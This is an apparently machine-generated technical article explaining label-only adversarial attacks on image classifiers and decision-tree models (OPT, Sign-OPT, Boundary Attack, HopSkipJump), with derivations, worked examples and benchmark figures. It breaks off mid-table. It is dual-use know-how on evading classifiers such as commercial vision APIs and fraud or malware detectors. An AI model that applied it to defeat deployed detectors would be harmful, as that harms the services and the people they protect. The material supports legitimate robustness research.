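# Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks as a Search over Directions: OPT, Sign-OPT, Sign Flip, RayS and Bayesian Variants

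## What an attacker can learn from labels alone

A hard-label adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it, using only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker submits a series of images, receives a single class name such as "cat" for each, and uses these labels to work out how to alter the original image. Researchers also call these attacks decision-based or label-only. The first one that worked on large image-recognition networks dates from 2017, and new ones were still appearing in September 2026.

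### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a photograph that a network correctly labels "tiger cat" but labels "bus" after small changes to the pixel values.

Let f be the classifier, x0 the original image and y0 its correct label. An untargeted attacker looks for a nearby image x with any wrong label, so that f(x) ≠ y0. A targeted attacker looks for one with f(x) = t, where t is a particular class chosen beforehand. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all inputs that meet the attacker's condition the adversarial region. The edge of this region is the decision boundary.

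Whether a changed image is "nearby" depends on how the change is measured. A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, where d is the dimension. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528. Attack papers usually scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Adding 0.01 to every value of such an image gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9. Changing only one value by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms. This second change is much smaller than the first in L2 but fifty times larger in L-infinity, which is why an attack designed for one norm can do poorly under the other.

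Many experiments fix a perturbation limit ε and count an attack as successful only if its change to the image stays within that limit. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses L-infinity limits of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 images in ten classes) and 0.05 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). A limit of 0.031 is about eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

### Three levels of access

Attacks differ most in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes. The standard white-box attacks are PGD (projected gradient descent) and C&W (named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner). A score-based attacker lacks the weights but sees the model's confidence in each class, either as probabilities or as logits, the raw scores from which the model computes them. A hard-label,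 or decision-based, attacker sees only the top class. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls both score-based and decision-based attacks "black-box", but Chen and Gu use that term only for attackers who see scores. Some attackers also have a surrogate model, a second classifier whose gradients they use to estimate the target's.

The most restricted setting is worth studying because many deployed systems return only a decision. Brendel and colleagues tried their attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities. The attack used only the name each model returned. For most samples, it found altered images nearly indistinguishable from the originals, though these models were more resistant than the ImageNet networks had been.

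Each label requires one query, and queries take time and cost money. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) noted that Google's cloud vision service then accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and that an operator might treat many similar images as fraud. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may make for one image.

### Why the usual loss becomes a step

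White-box and score-based attacks mostly work by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the attack is from success. A common choice is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. When the margin falls below zero, the predicted label changes.

Take a classifier that sorts images into cats and dogs, and suppose that an "image" has only two numbers in it. The attacker starts from a cat and adds a to the first number and b to the second. Let the margin be

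m(a, b) = 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.6b.

An attacker who can see scores finds that the margin is 0.60 at the start, 0.58 after raising the first number by 0.1, and 0.54 after raising only the second by 0.1. From these three queries, the attacker learns that the second number affects the margin three times as much as the first. An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" from all three queries and can't tell which number matters more.

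Feeding the label into the loss does not help. A label amounts to a score of 1 for the named class and 0 for the other, so the margin becomes 1 everywhere on the cat side and −1 everywhere on the dog side. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) points out that this turns the smooth loss of the C&W attack into a discontinuous step function. In the example, if the attacker changes only the first number, the step comes at a = 3. A test move of 0.1 from any point below 2.9 gives an estimated slope of exactly zero. A move from 2.95 to 3.05 gives −2/0.1 = −20, and a shorter one from 2.995 to 3.005 gives −200. These estimates depend on the length of the test move, not on the true slope, which is −0.2 throughout. From either of the last two moves, the attacker learns only that the boundary lies between the two points. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray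 Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem as hard for this reason, because the label typically changes only at or near the boundary and the search has to stay in that narrow region.

### Slopes from values alone

Score-based attackers do without gradients by using zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values. Its basic tool is the finite difference, which is the change in the function's value between two nearby points divided by the distance between them. In the cat-and-dog example, the finite differences are (0.58 − 0.60)/0.1 = −0.2 and (0.54 − 0.60)/0.1 = −0.6, so the gradient is (−0.2, −0.6). Moving in the opposite direction, along (0.2, 0.6), reaches the boundary after about 0.95, the shortest possible distance.

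That took one query for the starting point and one for each input value. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it would take 150,529 queries per gradient. A version that uses fewer queries picks a random direction u, measures the slope along it, multiplies u by that slope, and averages the results over several directions. This estimate is less accurate. According to *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the leading term in its squared error is proportional to the dimension d divided by the number of directions sampled. A shorter test move brings the estimate closer to the true slope, until noise in the system swamps the difference being measured. Choosing directions at right angles to one another also helps, because they overlap less in what they measure, as *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025)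 discusses in detail.

All of this needs a function whose value responds to small moves. A label does not.

### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Two early attacks deal with the problem by staying at the boundary, and later papers use them as standard comparisons.

Boundary Attack, the method of Brendel and colleagues, is a random walk. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label: random noise for an untargeted attack, or any picture of the target class for a targeted one. At each step it draws a random perturbation, adjusts it to keep the image at the same distance from the original, and then moves slightly towards the original. It keeps the result if it is still adversarial and otherwise draws again. The attack tunes the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them stay adversarial, a sign that the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet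 network, its median squared distortion was less than half that of the white-box C&W attack, although another white-box attack, DeepFool, did better than both. Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, averaged over 20 images, which is eleven hours per image at 1,800 requests a minute. The changes become hard to see long before the walk converges.

HopSkipJump, from Chen and colleagues, uses the failed moves that Boundary Attack discards. Each round begins with a binary search between the original and the current adversarial image to find a point almost exactly on the boundary. The attack then queries a batch of small random perturbations around that point, 100 in the first round and more later. It weights each perturbation by +1 if the result is adversarial and −1 if it is not, then averages the weighted perturbations. The average points approximately opposite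 to the gradient of the margin, which is the direction in which the margin falls fastest and leads into the adversarial region. In the cat-and-dog example, it would recover the direction of (0.2, 0.6) but not the length. The attack takes a step in the estimated direction, halving the step size until the new image is adversarial. The estimate holds only near the boundary, so every round has to return there.

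### Two ways of reporting results

One convention is to fix the number of queries and report the mean or median size of the resulting change over the test images. The table gives median L2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images. Cheng and colleagues introduced the OPT attack.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
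|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 36.86 corresponds to about 24 brightness steps per input value, and 0.84 to about half a step. OPT is ahead of Boundary Attack at 1,000 and 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000, so their ranking depends on the query budget. Targeted attacks are much harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance for them was 10.95 after 20,000 queries. To avoid depending on a single budget, *CGBA* (2023) also reports the area under the curve of median distance against queries, which favours attacks that reach small distances early.

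The other convention fixes ε as well as the budget and reports the attack success rate, the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within ε. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a decision-based attack normally starts inside the adversarial region, whereas a score-based attack starts outside it. Without the limit ε, attacks such as HopSkipJump therefore have a success rate near 100% from the start, as *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out. The success rate also gives the robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model has 90% accuracy and the attack has a 40% success rate, the robust accuracy is 90% × 0.6 = 54%.

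The two conventions can rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack reaches distances of 1, 1 and 13 on three images, and another reaches 4 on each. The second attack has the lower mean distance, 4 against 5, but with ε = 3 the first succeeds on two of the three images and the second on none. Xu and colleagues found a small reversal of this kind in untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. After 4,000 queries, their own attack, PARS-OPT, had a lower mean distortion than the earlier Prior-OPT, 12.25 against 12.66, but Prior-OPT had the higher success rate, 65.6% against 65.1%. The difference in success rate is only five images out of 1,000, so these results are no evidence that either attack is better.

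A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few very hard images, but *Back in Black* (2021) objects that a median alone does not show what share of the images an attack defeated. Average query counts need similar care, because papers usually compute them over successful attacks only. In Chen and Gu's experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits), OPT averaged 3,261 queries and its successor Sign-OPT 3,784, but OPT succeeded on 20.9% of the images and Sign-OPT on 62.8%. OPT's lower average does not show that it is more efficient, because it covers only the easiest images.

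### Replacing the label with something measurable

Unlike Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which search for a better image, OPT and the attacks that followed it search for a better direction. They replace the label with a quantity that the attacker can measure or compare, usually the distance from the original image to the boundary along a given direction.

In the cat-and-dog example, that distance is 3 if the attacker changes only the first number and 1 if the attacker changes only the second. The attacker can measure it using only labels. If the image is a cat at distance 0 and a dog at distance 4, ten queries of binary search locate the boundary to within 0.004. Unlike the label, the distance usually changes a little when the direction changes a little, so finite differences work again. Comparing two directions takes even fewer queries. Once the attacker knows that the boundary is 3 away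 in the first direction, a single query at distance 3 in the second direction returns "dog", which shows that the boundary is closer in that direction.

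## The OPT attack: minimising the distance to the decision boundary

OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary lies closest to the original image. Cheng and colleagues introduced it in July 2018 and published an expanded version at ICLR in 2019. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) credits OPT with starting the line of label-only attacks that work by optimisation. Xu and colleagues' attacks from December 2025 still minimise the same function, the distance to the boundary in a given direction.

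### The boundary distance g(θ)

Let θ be a direction and ‖θ‖ its length. For an untargeted attack, Cheng and colleagues define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x0 + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y0.

Dividing by ‖θ‖ gives the direction a length of 1, so λ is the L2 distance from the original image, and doubling θ doesn't change the distance to the boundary. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x0 + λθ/‖θ‖) = t, where t is the target class. If a ray runs from "cat" through "dog" into "bus", an untargeted attack measures the distance to where "dog" begins, while an attack targeting "bus" measures the distance to where "bus" begins.

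Some rays never reach a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the target class. Xu and colleagues set g(θ) to infinity for these rays. They also replace "smallest" with the infimum (the greatest lower bound), because the model may still classify the point exactly on the boundary correctly. Image values must stay between 0 and 1, so in practice λ has an upper limit.

The attack then looks for the direction θ* with the lowest g. The adversarial example is the point where that ray meets the boundary:

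x* = x0 + g(θ*) · θ*/‖θ*‖.

Searching over directions has the same minimum distance as searching over images. Any adversarial image x at distance r from x0 lies on the ray from x0 through x, so g in that direction is at most r. The lowest value of g over all directions is therefore the size of the smallest adversarial change.

### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is 1 away. Let φ be the angle between θ and the shortest path to the boundary. Travelling a distance λ along θ brings the image λ cos φ closer to the boundary, so

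g = 1/cos φ.

The distance is 1 at 0°, 1.15 at 30°, 2 at 60° and 5.76 at 80°. At 90° the ray runs parallel to the boundary, and beyond 90° it points away, so g is infinite. Below 90°, g is smooth and has a single minimum, so an attacker who keeps turning θ to reduce g reaches the shortest path.

Picking directions at random works badly because in high dimensions almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the shortest path. For a random direction, cos φ is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. With d = 150,528 that is 0.0026, which gives an angle of 89.85° and a distance 388 times the minimum. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary.

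Cheng and colleagues included random search as a baseline. On MNIST, 300,000 random directions per image produced an adversarial example within a distance of 1.0 for only 2% of the images, while OPT averaged a distance of 1.01 with less than half as many queries. On ImageNet, 480,000 random directions produced no adversarial example within 3.11, OPT's average distance.

### Where the distance jumps

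Cheng and colleagues call g "usually continuous", which finite differences require. They support this claim with plots for three classifiers with two-dimensional inputs: one with a circular boundary, a three-layer neural network and a tree model. In all three plots g is continuous, even though the label changes abruptly.

The function g can jump as well. Suppose an adversarial disc of radius 1 has its centre at distance 5 from x0. Behind it, at distance 10 from x0, is a flat boundary at right angles to the line from x0 to the disc's centre. Here φ is the angle between the ray and that line. At φ = 0 the ray enters the disc at distance 4. The entry point recedes as φ grows, until at 11.54° the ray only touches the edge of the disc, at distance √(5² − 1²) ≈ 4.9. At a slightly larger angle the ray misses the disc and continues to the flat boundary, so g jumps from about 4.9 to 10/cos 11.54°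 ≈ 10.2.

A finite difference across this jump is useless as an estimate of the slope. Between 11.5° and 11.6°, g rises by about 5.4, which gives an estimate of 54 per degree, while the true slope just outside the disc is about 0.04 per degree.

These jumps occur where a ray grazes an adversarial region without entering it. This doesn't happen when the region surrounds x0 like a simple wall, but it does when there are separate pockets or overhangs. Three two-dimensional plots can't show how common pockets and overhangs are in the 150,528 dimensions of a photograph.

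A continuous g can still have several local minima, and a descent method stops at whichever one it reaches. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect by attacking one MNIST image from about 400 random starting directions, using OPT's successor Sign-OPT, which minimises the same g. On a neural network, the final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, so the worst starting direction gave a distance about 14% larger than the best. The white-box C&W attack, restarted in the same way, gave distances concentrated between 1.41 and 1.47.

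### Finding the boundary along one ray

To measure g in a new direction, OPT first queries points at coarse, equal steps along the ray until the label is wrong. The boundary must lie within the last step, and binary search then narrows that interval.

Binary search alone is not enough, because it reliably finds the nearest boundary only if the label changes once between its two endpoints. On the central ray of the disc example, the label is wrong at distances between 4 and 6 and again beyond 10. Suppose the attacker knows that the label is wrong at 14 and searches between 0 and 14. The label is correct at the midpoint, 7, so the search discards everything closer than 7, including the whole disc, and converges to 10 instead of 4. For this reason, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Sign-OPT* that binary search works only in a small local region.

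The coarse search avoids this error only if its steps are short enough. With steps of 1.5, it finds a wrong label at 4.5 and then the correct distance, 4. With steps of 3.5, it queries 3.5, 7 and 10.5, misses the disc and again returns 10. Any fixed step will miss the disc on some rays, because the stretch of a ray inside the disc can be arbitrarily short near the disc's edge.

These errors never produce a false success, because the search returns the outer end of its final interval, which the attacker has queried and found adversarial. A missed crossing only makes the distance too large.

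The coarse search takes many queries, so OPT uses it only at the start. Later directions differ little from earlier ones, so the attack looks for the boundary near the last known distance v. It queries the model at distance v along the new direction. If the label is correct, the attack moves outwards in steps of 1% until the label is wrong; otherwise, it moves inwards in steps of 1% until the label is correct. Binary search then shrinks the interval between the last two points until it is shorter than a chosen tolerance.

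In the disc example, the result of this local search depends on the distance at which it starts. Turning the ray from 11.5° to 11.6° takes it off the disc, and the search needs about 75 steps of 1% to get from 4.8 out to 10.2. If the ray then turns back to 11.5°, the search still returns 10.2, although the disc is only 4.8 away, because the label is wrong at 10.2 and correct one step inwards. An attack that relied on the local search from there would follow the flat boundary to φ = 0 and stop at a distance of 10, missing the closer adversarial example at 4 on the same ray.

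### One step of the attack

OPT first draws 100 random directions, measures g along each, and keeps the one with the shortest distance. For a targeted attack it can instead point θ at an existing image of the target class, which guarantees that the ray reaches that class.

It then improves the direction with the random gradient-free method of Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, which applies the random-direction estimate from the previous section to g. With u drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the estimate is

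ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)]/β · u,

where β = 0.005 keeps the test move small. The new direction is θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size.

As an example, the cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section has margin 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.6b. The initial direction θ = (1, 0) changes only the first number, so g = 3. With u = (0, 1), the tilted direction (1, 0.005) reaches the boundary at 2.956. The estimated slope is (2.956 − 3)/0.005, or about −8.9, close to the true value of −9. The new direction is therefore (1, 8.9η). Step sizes η of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give distances of 1.10, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96. The best step size, 0.4, gives a distance within 0.2% of the shortest possible.

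For real images, Cheng and colleagues average the estimates from q = 20 random vectors, because a single estimate is very noisy. They choose η by a line search, which measures g at several step sizes. This takes extra queries, but the attacker doesn't have to tune η by hand. A Gaussian vector u with 150,528 entries is about 388 long, so βu would have a length of 1.9, nearly twice that of a θ of length 1. The attacker therefore has to scale u down to keep the turn small, as the local search requires.

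### What one step costs

Suppose the current distance is 3 and the tolerance is 0.001. One query tests the new ray at 3, and another tests it at 3.03 or 2.97, depending on the first label. If the boundary has moved by less than 1%, the two labels differ and the boundary lies in an interval 0.03 wide. Five halvings make the interval shorter than 0.001. Evaluating g once therefore takes seven queries, and evaluating it for 20 random directions takes 140. A line search over five step sizes adds at least 35, and more if the distance changes by several percent, because each further 1% takes another query. One change of direction therefore takes at least 175 queries.

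A tolerance of 0.001 is too loose for images, however. An error of 0.001 in the distance, divided by β = 0.005, becomes an error of 0.2 in the slope. This is small compared with a slope of −8.9, but in high dimensions the slope along a random u of length 1 is typically smaller than the full gradient by a factor of √d, which is 28 even for MNIST. A gradient of length 3 would then give slopes of around 0.1, and the error would be larger than the slopes themselves. With a tolerance of one millionth, the binary search needs 15 halvings instead of five. Each value of g then takes 17 queries, and a full step takes at least 425.

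OPT used roughly 237,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, which at these rates allows at most 560 steps at the tighter tolerance. It uses most of the queries to measure exactly how far the boundary has moved. Sign-OPT avoids this by checking only whether the boundary has moved closer or further away, which takes a single query.

### The convergence theorem

Unlike Boundary Attack, OPT has a convergence guarantee. Cheng and colleagues proved it and describe it as the first guaranteed convergence rate for a label-only attack.

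Their theorem assumes that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a constant L1 times the distance between two directions. It also assumes that g has a finite lowest value. Let δ be the gradient length that the attacker is willing to accept. If β is at most δ/(dL1), and the error in each measured distance is of order βδ² or less, then the number of iterations needed is at most of order

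d/δ².

After that many iterations, the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over all iterations, is at most δ². Halving δ quadruples the bound on iterations, and going from an MNIST digit (d = 784) to a 224 × 224 colour photograph multiplies it by 192. Each iteration needs several binary searches, but the number of steps in each search grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If g has kinks but no jumps, the bound on iterations is weaker, of order d²/δ³.

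A small gradient means that the distance barely changes with small changes in direction, which may happen at a poor local minimum. In the disc example, the theorem's conclusion holds both at the flat boundary, at a distance of 10, and at the near side of the disc, at a distance of 4.

The assumptions are also stronger than they look. A jump violates them, and so does even a flat boundary if all directions are included, because the slope of 1/cos φ grows without limit as φ approaches 90°. The experiments fall outside the theorem too. With β = 0.005 and d = 150,528, the condition on β holds only if δ is at least 753 times L1. For a flat boundary at distance 1, L1 is at least 1, so the theorem would guarantee only a gradient shorter than about 753, which is too weak a bound to help an attacker.

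The published proof also has a gap. One step assumes that the average gradient length is at most δ², but the theorem would give only δ. A standard inequality repairs this without changing the rate. The theorem is best read as describing how the number of iterations grows with d and δ when g is smooth. The evidence that OPT works as a practical attack comes from the experiments.

### Results on image classifiers

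Cheng and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST (99.5% accuracy) and CIFAR-10 (82.5%), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet (76%). They stopped each attack at several points and recorded the mean L2 distance and the mean number of queries.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, stopped early | 1.122 (60,293) | 0.158 (123,879) | 5.98 (123,407) |
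| Boundary Attack, stopped late | 1.109 (143,357) | 0.150 (220,144) | 3.77 (260,797) |
| OPT, stopped early | 1.188 (22,940) | 0.205 (40,941) | 6.98 (71,100) |
| OPT, stopped midway | 1.049 (51,683) | 0.163 (77,327) | 4.71 (127,086) |
| OPT, stopped late | 1.011 (126,486) | 0.145 (133,662) | 3.11 (237,342) |
| C&W (white-box) | 0.992 | 0.101 | 1.94 |

*Mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks, with mean queries per image in brackets.*

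OPT reached a smaller mean distance than Boundary Attack on all three datasets. On MNIST, its mean distance was within 2% of that of C&W, a white-box attack. On ImageNet, it was still 61% larger than C&W's after 237,342 queries. The median ImageNet distances, 2.07 for OPT and 2.79 for Boundary Attack, were lower than the means, so a minority of hard images raised both means.

When Cheng and colleagues tuned C&W's main parameter for each image, C&W did much better than either label-only attack on ImageNet. Boundary Attack had done better than C&W on ResNet-50 in the original Boundary Attack experiments, but Cheng and colleagues point out that those experiments ran C&W with a single setting of that parameter.

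The paper concludes that OPT reaches smaller or similar distances with "3-4 times less queries", but the table supports this in one of the six comparisons. To compare the attacks at equal distance, one can interpolate linearly between OPT's neighbouring results and estimate how many queries it would have needed to match Boundary Attack.

| Boundary Attack result to match | Boundary Attack queries | OPT queries (interpolated) | Saving |
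|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.122 | 60,293 | 36,500 | 1.6 times |
| MNIST, 1.109 | 143,357 | 39,300 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, 0.158 | 123,879 | 93,500 | 1.3 times |
| CIFAR-10, 0.150 | 220,144 | 117,500 | 1.9 times |
| ImageNet, 5.98 | 123,407 | 95,800 | 1.3 times |
| ImageNet, 3.77 | 260,797 | 191,800 | 1.4 times |

The straight line probably understates the saving somewhat, because such attacks improve quickly at first and slowly later. But the one large figure comes from a stretch in which Boundary Attack more than doubled its queries and improved by only about 1%. A second estimate in the same paper, based on curves of distance against queries, is a speed-up of nearly two times, which is closer to the typical row.

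Results for targeted attacks were more mixed. On MNIST, OPT reached a mean distance of 1.85 after 46,248 queries, while Boundary Attack needed 192,018, more than four times as many, to reach 1.87. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack did better. After about 141,000 queries, its mean distance was 0.221, compared with 0.237 for OPT, and OPT was still at 0.230 after 186,753 queries.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues later reran both attacks with much smaller query budgets. OPT did much better on CIFAR-10. After 12,000 queries, its mean distance was 0.33, compared with 0.78 for Boundary Attack, and it had succeeded within a distance limit of 0.5 on 61% of the images, compared with 29%. On ImageNet, after 160,000 queries, OPT had a slightly lower mean distance (4.27 against 4.62), but Boundary Attack had succeeded within a limit of 3.0 on more images (42% against 34%). OPT also fell behind Boundary Attack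 at 20,000 queries in the HopSkipJump comparison in the previous section, so there is little evidence that it has a consistent advantage on ImageNet.

The number of random vectors per step, q, had a large effect on both the query count and the final distance. With q = 1 on MNIST, OPT stopped at a mean distance of 2.05 after 9,820 queries. With q = 5 it reached 1.055 after 59,901, and with q = 15 it reached 1.026 after 71,045. The main experiments used q = 20, which needed 126,486 queries to reach 1.011. Raising q from 15 to 20 therefore took 78% more queries and reduced the distance by 1.5%.

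### The L-infinity version

The 2019 version of the paper adds an attack for the L-infinity norm. Measuring g directly in that norm makes it harder to optimise, because only the largest entry of θ then counts. Cheng and colleagues instead fix a perturbation limit ε and penalise changes that exceed it. The penalty is the sum of the squared amounts by which the change to each input value exceeds ε at the boundary point along θ. It is zero exactly when every change is within ε, and it depends on every entry that is still too large.

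They compared this version with Limited Attack, an earlier method by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that uses many labels to estimate the missing scores. Both methods ran targeted attacks on Inception V3 using 50 ImageNet images, with at most a million queries per image. With a limit of ε = 0.30, both succeeded on every image, but OPT averaged 167,080 queries and Limited Attack 436,561. At ε = 0.15, OPT succeeded on 90% of the images and Limited Attack on 50%. Both limits are loose by later standards. The smaller one, about 38 brightness steps out of 255, is three times the limit that Chen and Gu used for ImageNet in the RayS experiments.

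### Attacking decision trees

OPT needs only labels and a decision boundary, so it works on models that are not neural networks. Cheng and colleagues tried it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a value is above 0.4, and returns the number stored at the end of the path. Companies use these models widely, and *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives fraud and malware detection as examples.

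The output of such a model is constant until an input value crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds, so PGD and C&W cannot use it to find an adversarial example, even when the attacker has the complete model. Small finite differences of the scores are usually zero as well. The distance to the boundary still varies with direction, so OPT can minimise it as it does for a neural network.

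The experiment used two models. One had 100 trees and classified MNIST digits with 98.1% accuracy. The other had 255 trees and was trained on HIGGS, a two-class dataset of simulated particle collisions. The table gives the mean L2 distances.

| Dataset | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.346 (4,229 queries) | 0.218 (11,139) | 0.170 (29,598) |
| MNIST | 0.611 (5,125 queries) | 0.558 (11,858) | 0.551 (32,230) |

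On MNIST, the distance OPT found for the tree model was about half that for the neural network, and finding it took fewer queries. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) had already studied how to evade boosted trees, so Cheng and colleagues overstated their result when they called it the first to uncover the vulnerability of these models. The 2015 paper proved that finding an input with a chosen label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP. It also gave an exact but slow algorithm for finding the smallest change. OPT added an attack that needs no access to the trees and takes a few thousand queries.

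The MNIST result hardly improved between 11,858 and 32,230 queries, and later work suggests that OPT was stuck rather than at the smallest possible change. Xiao and colleagues reran OPT on the same two kinds of model and compared it with a version that keeps many directions at once, drops the worst and samples new ones near the best. This version reduced the mean distance from 0.169 to 0.103 on HIGGS and from 0.952 to 0.722 on MNIST. Their MNIST figure for plain OPT is much higher than the original 0.551, although they describe the model as the same one, so their results can be safely compared only with each other. They also found that, depending on the starting direction, Sign-OPT's final distance on one MNIST image ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 for a tree model but only from 1.36 to 1.55 for the network.

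Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, measured the remaining gap by computing the exact minimum. On a larger MNIST model with 200 trees per class, the smallest adversarial change averaged 0.043 in L2 norm, equivalent to changing one pixel by 11 brightness steps. Sign-OPT, minimising g from labels alone, averaged 1.20, which is 28 times the minimum. Their own white-box attack for trees averaged 0.072. On a small breast-cancer dataset, however, Sign-OPT's 0.310 was close to the minimum of 0.280.

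They explain the failures by the shape of the boundary. Trees divide the input space into rectangular blocks, so the boundary has flat faces and corners. An attacker moving along it may have to move further from the original example before reaching a closer corner, and a search that accepts only shorter distances will not do this. A label-only attack can therefore prove that a tree model is vulnerable, but a large distance from such an attack is weak evidence that the model is robust. The exact method, however, is much slower. On HIGGS, in the L-infinity norm, it took 52 minutes per example, while Sign-OPT took half a second and returned a change about twice as large as necessary.

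## Sign-OPT: learning the sign of a slope from one query

Sign-OPT minimises the same boundary distance g(θ) as OPT, but it uses one query per small change of direction to learn whether the distance gets shorter or longer, not by how much. Cheng, Singh and colleagues presented the attack at ICLR in 2020 and reported that it needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

### The single-query sign test

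Suppose the attacker has already measured g(θ) in the current direction θ. To test a random vector u, the attacker tilts the direction slightly, to θ + σu, where σ is a small number like OPT's β. The attacker then queries the point at the old distance along the new direction:

x0 + g(θ) · (θ + σu)/‖θ + σu‖.

If the label is wrong, the boundary in the new direction is at this distance or closer, and the attacker records −1. If the label is still correct, the boundary appears to be further away, and the attacker records +1. In a targeted attack, the attacker records −1 if the label is the target class and +1 otherwise.

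In the earlier cat-and-dog classifier, with margin 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.6b, the direction θ = (1, 0) reaches the boundary at a distance of 3. With u = (0, 1) and σ = 0.005, the test point is about (3, 0.015), where the margin is −0.009. The model returns "dog", so the attacker records −1 and knows that increasing the second number in θ shortens the distance. OPT needed seven queries to find that the slope here is about −8.9.

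A wrong label is stronger evidence than a correct one. It proves that the new ray has an adversarial example at the old distance. A correct label shows only that this one point is not adversarial, and the ray may already have passed through a small adversarial pocket closer to the original image. In that case the attacker records +1 even though the new direction is better.

An error in g(θ) can also make the test return the wrong sign. Binary search usually overestimates this distance slightly. If the estimate is too long by 0.00008 and the tilt lengthens the true distance by 0.00005, the test point is still adversarial and the attacker wrongly records −1. The attacker therefore needs a precise value of g(θ), but only for the current direction.

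### One step of the attack

Sign-OPT draws q random vectors u₁, …, u_q, tests each with one query, and adds them up with their signs:

ĝ = Σ sign(g(θ + σuᵢ) − g(θ)) · uᵢ.

The new direction is θ − ηĝ, so the attack turns towards the vectors that shortened the distance and away from those that lengthened it. As in OPT, a line search chooses the step size η, and a local search then measures g in the new direction. The attack also starts as OPT does, except that a targeted attack tries the directions towards 100 images of the target class and keeps the best.

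With a single vector u, the sign of the slope is enough, because OPT and Sign-OPT turn the search direction the same way and the line search sets how far. In the cat-and-dog example, the new direction is (1, η), and η = 3 gives the shortest possible distance, 0.95.

When Sign-OPT combines several vectors, it loses their relative weights. Suppose two vectors at right angles have slopes of −3 and −1. OPT turns three times as far along the first as along the second, while Sign-OPT turns equally along both, so the directions in which the two methods turn differ by 27°. If the slopes are −3 and −0.1, they differ by 43°.

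An OPT step with 20 vectors uses at least 425 queries, 85 of them for the line search. A Sign-OPT step with q = 200 and the same line search uses about 285 queries and tests ten times as many vectors.

### Why losing the magnitudes costs little

How good an estimate is depends on the angle between it and the true gradient. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculated the expected cosine of this angle for a version of Sign-OPT whose q random vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. They assume that g is differentiable at θ and that σ is small enough for every sign to be right. The expected cosine is then

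√q · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2)) ≈ √(2q/(πd)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

In high dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the gradient is roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so its average absolute value is √(2/(πd)). Multiplying each vector by the sign of the slope along it makes all q contributions point the same way along the gradient, and they add up to about q√(2/(πd)). The q vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other, so their sum has length about √q. Dividing by this length gives the approximation √(2q/(πd)).

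If the attacker knew the exact slopes along the same vectors, the cosine would be about √(q/d). Knowing only their signs gives a cosine √(2/π), or about 0.80, times as large, whatever q and d are. The table uses q = 200.

| Images | Dimension d | Cosine from signs | Cosine from exact slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
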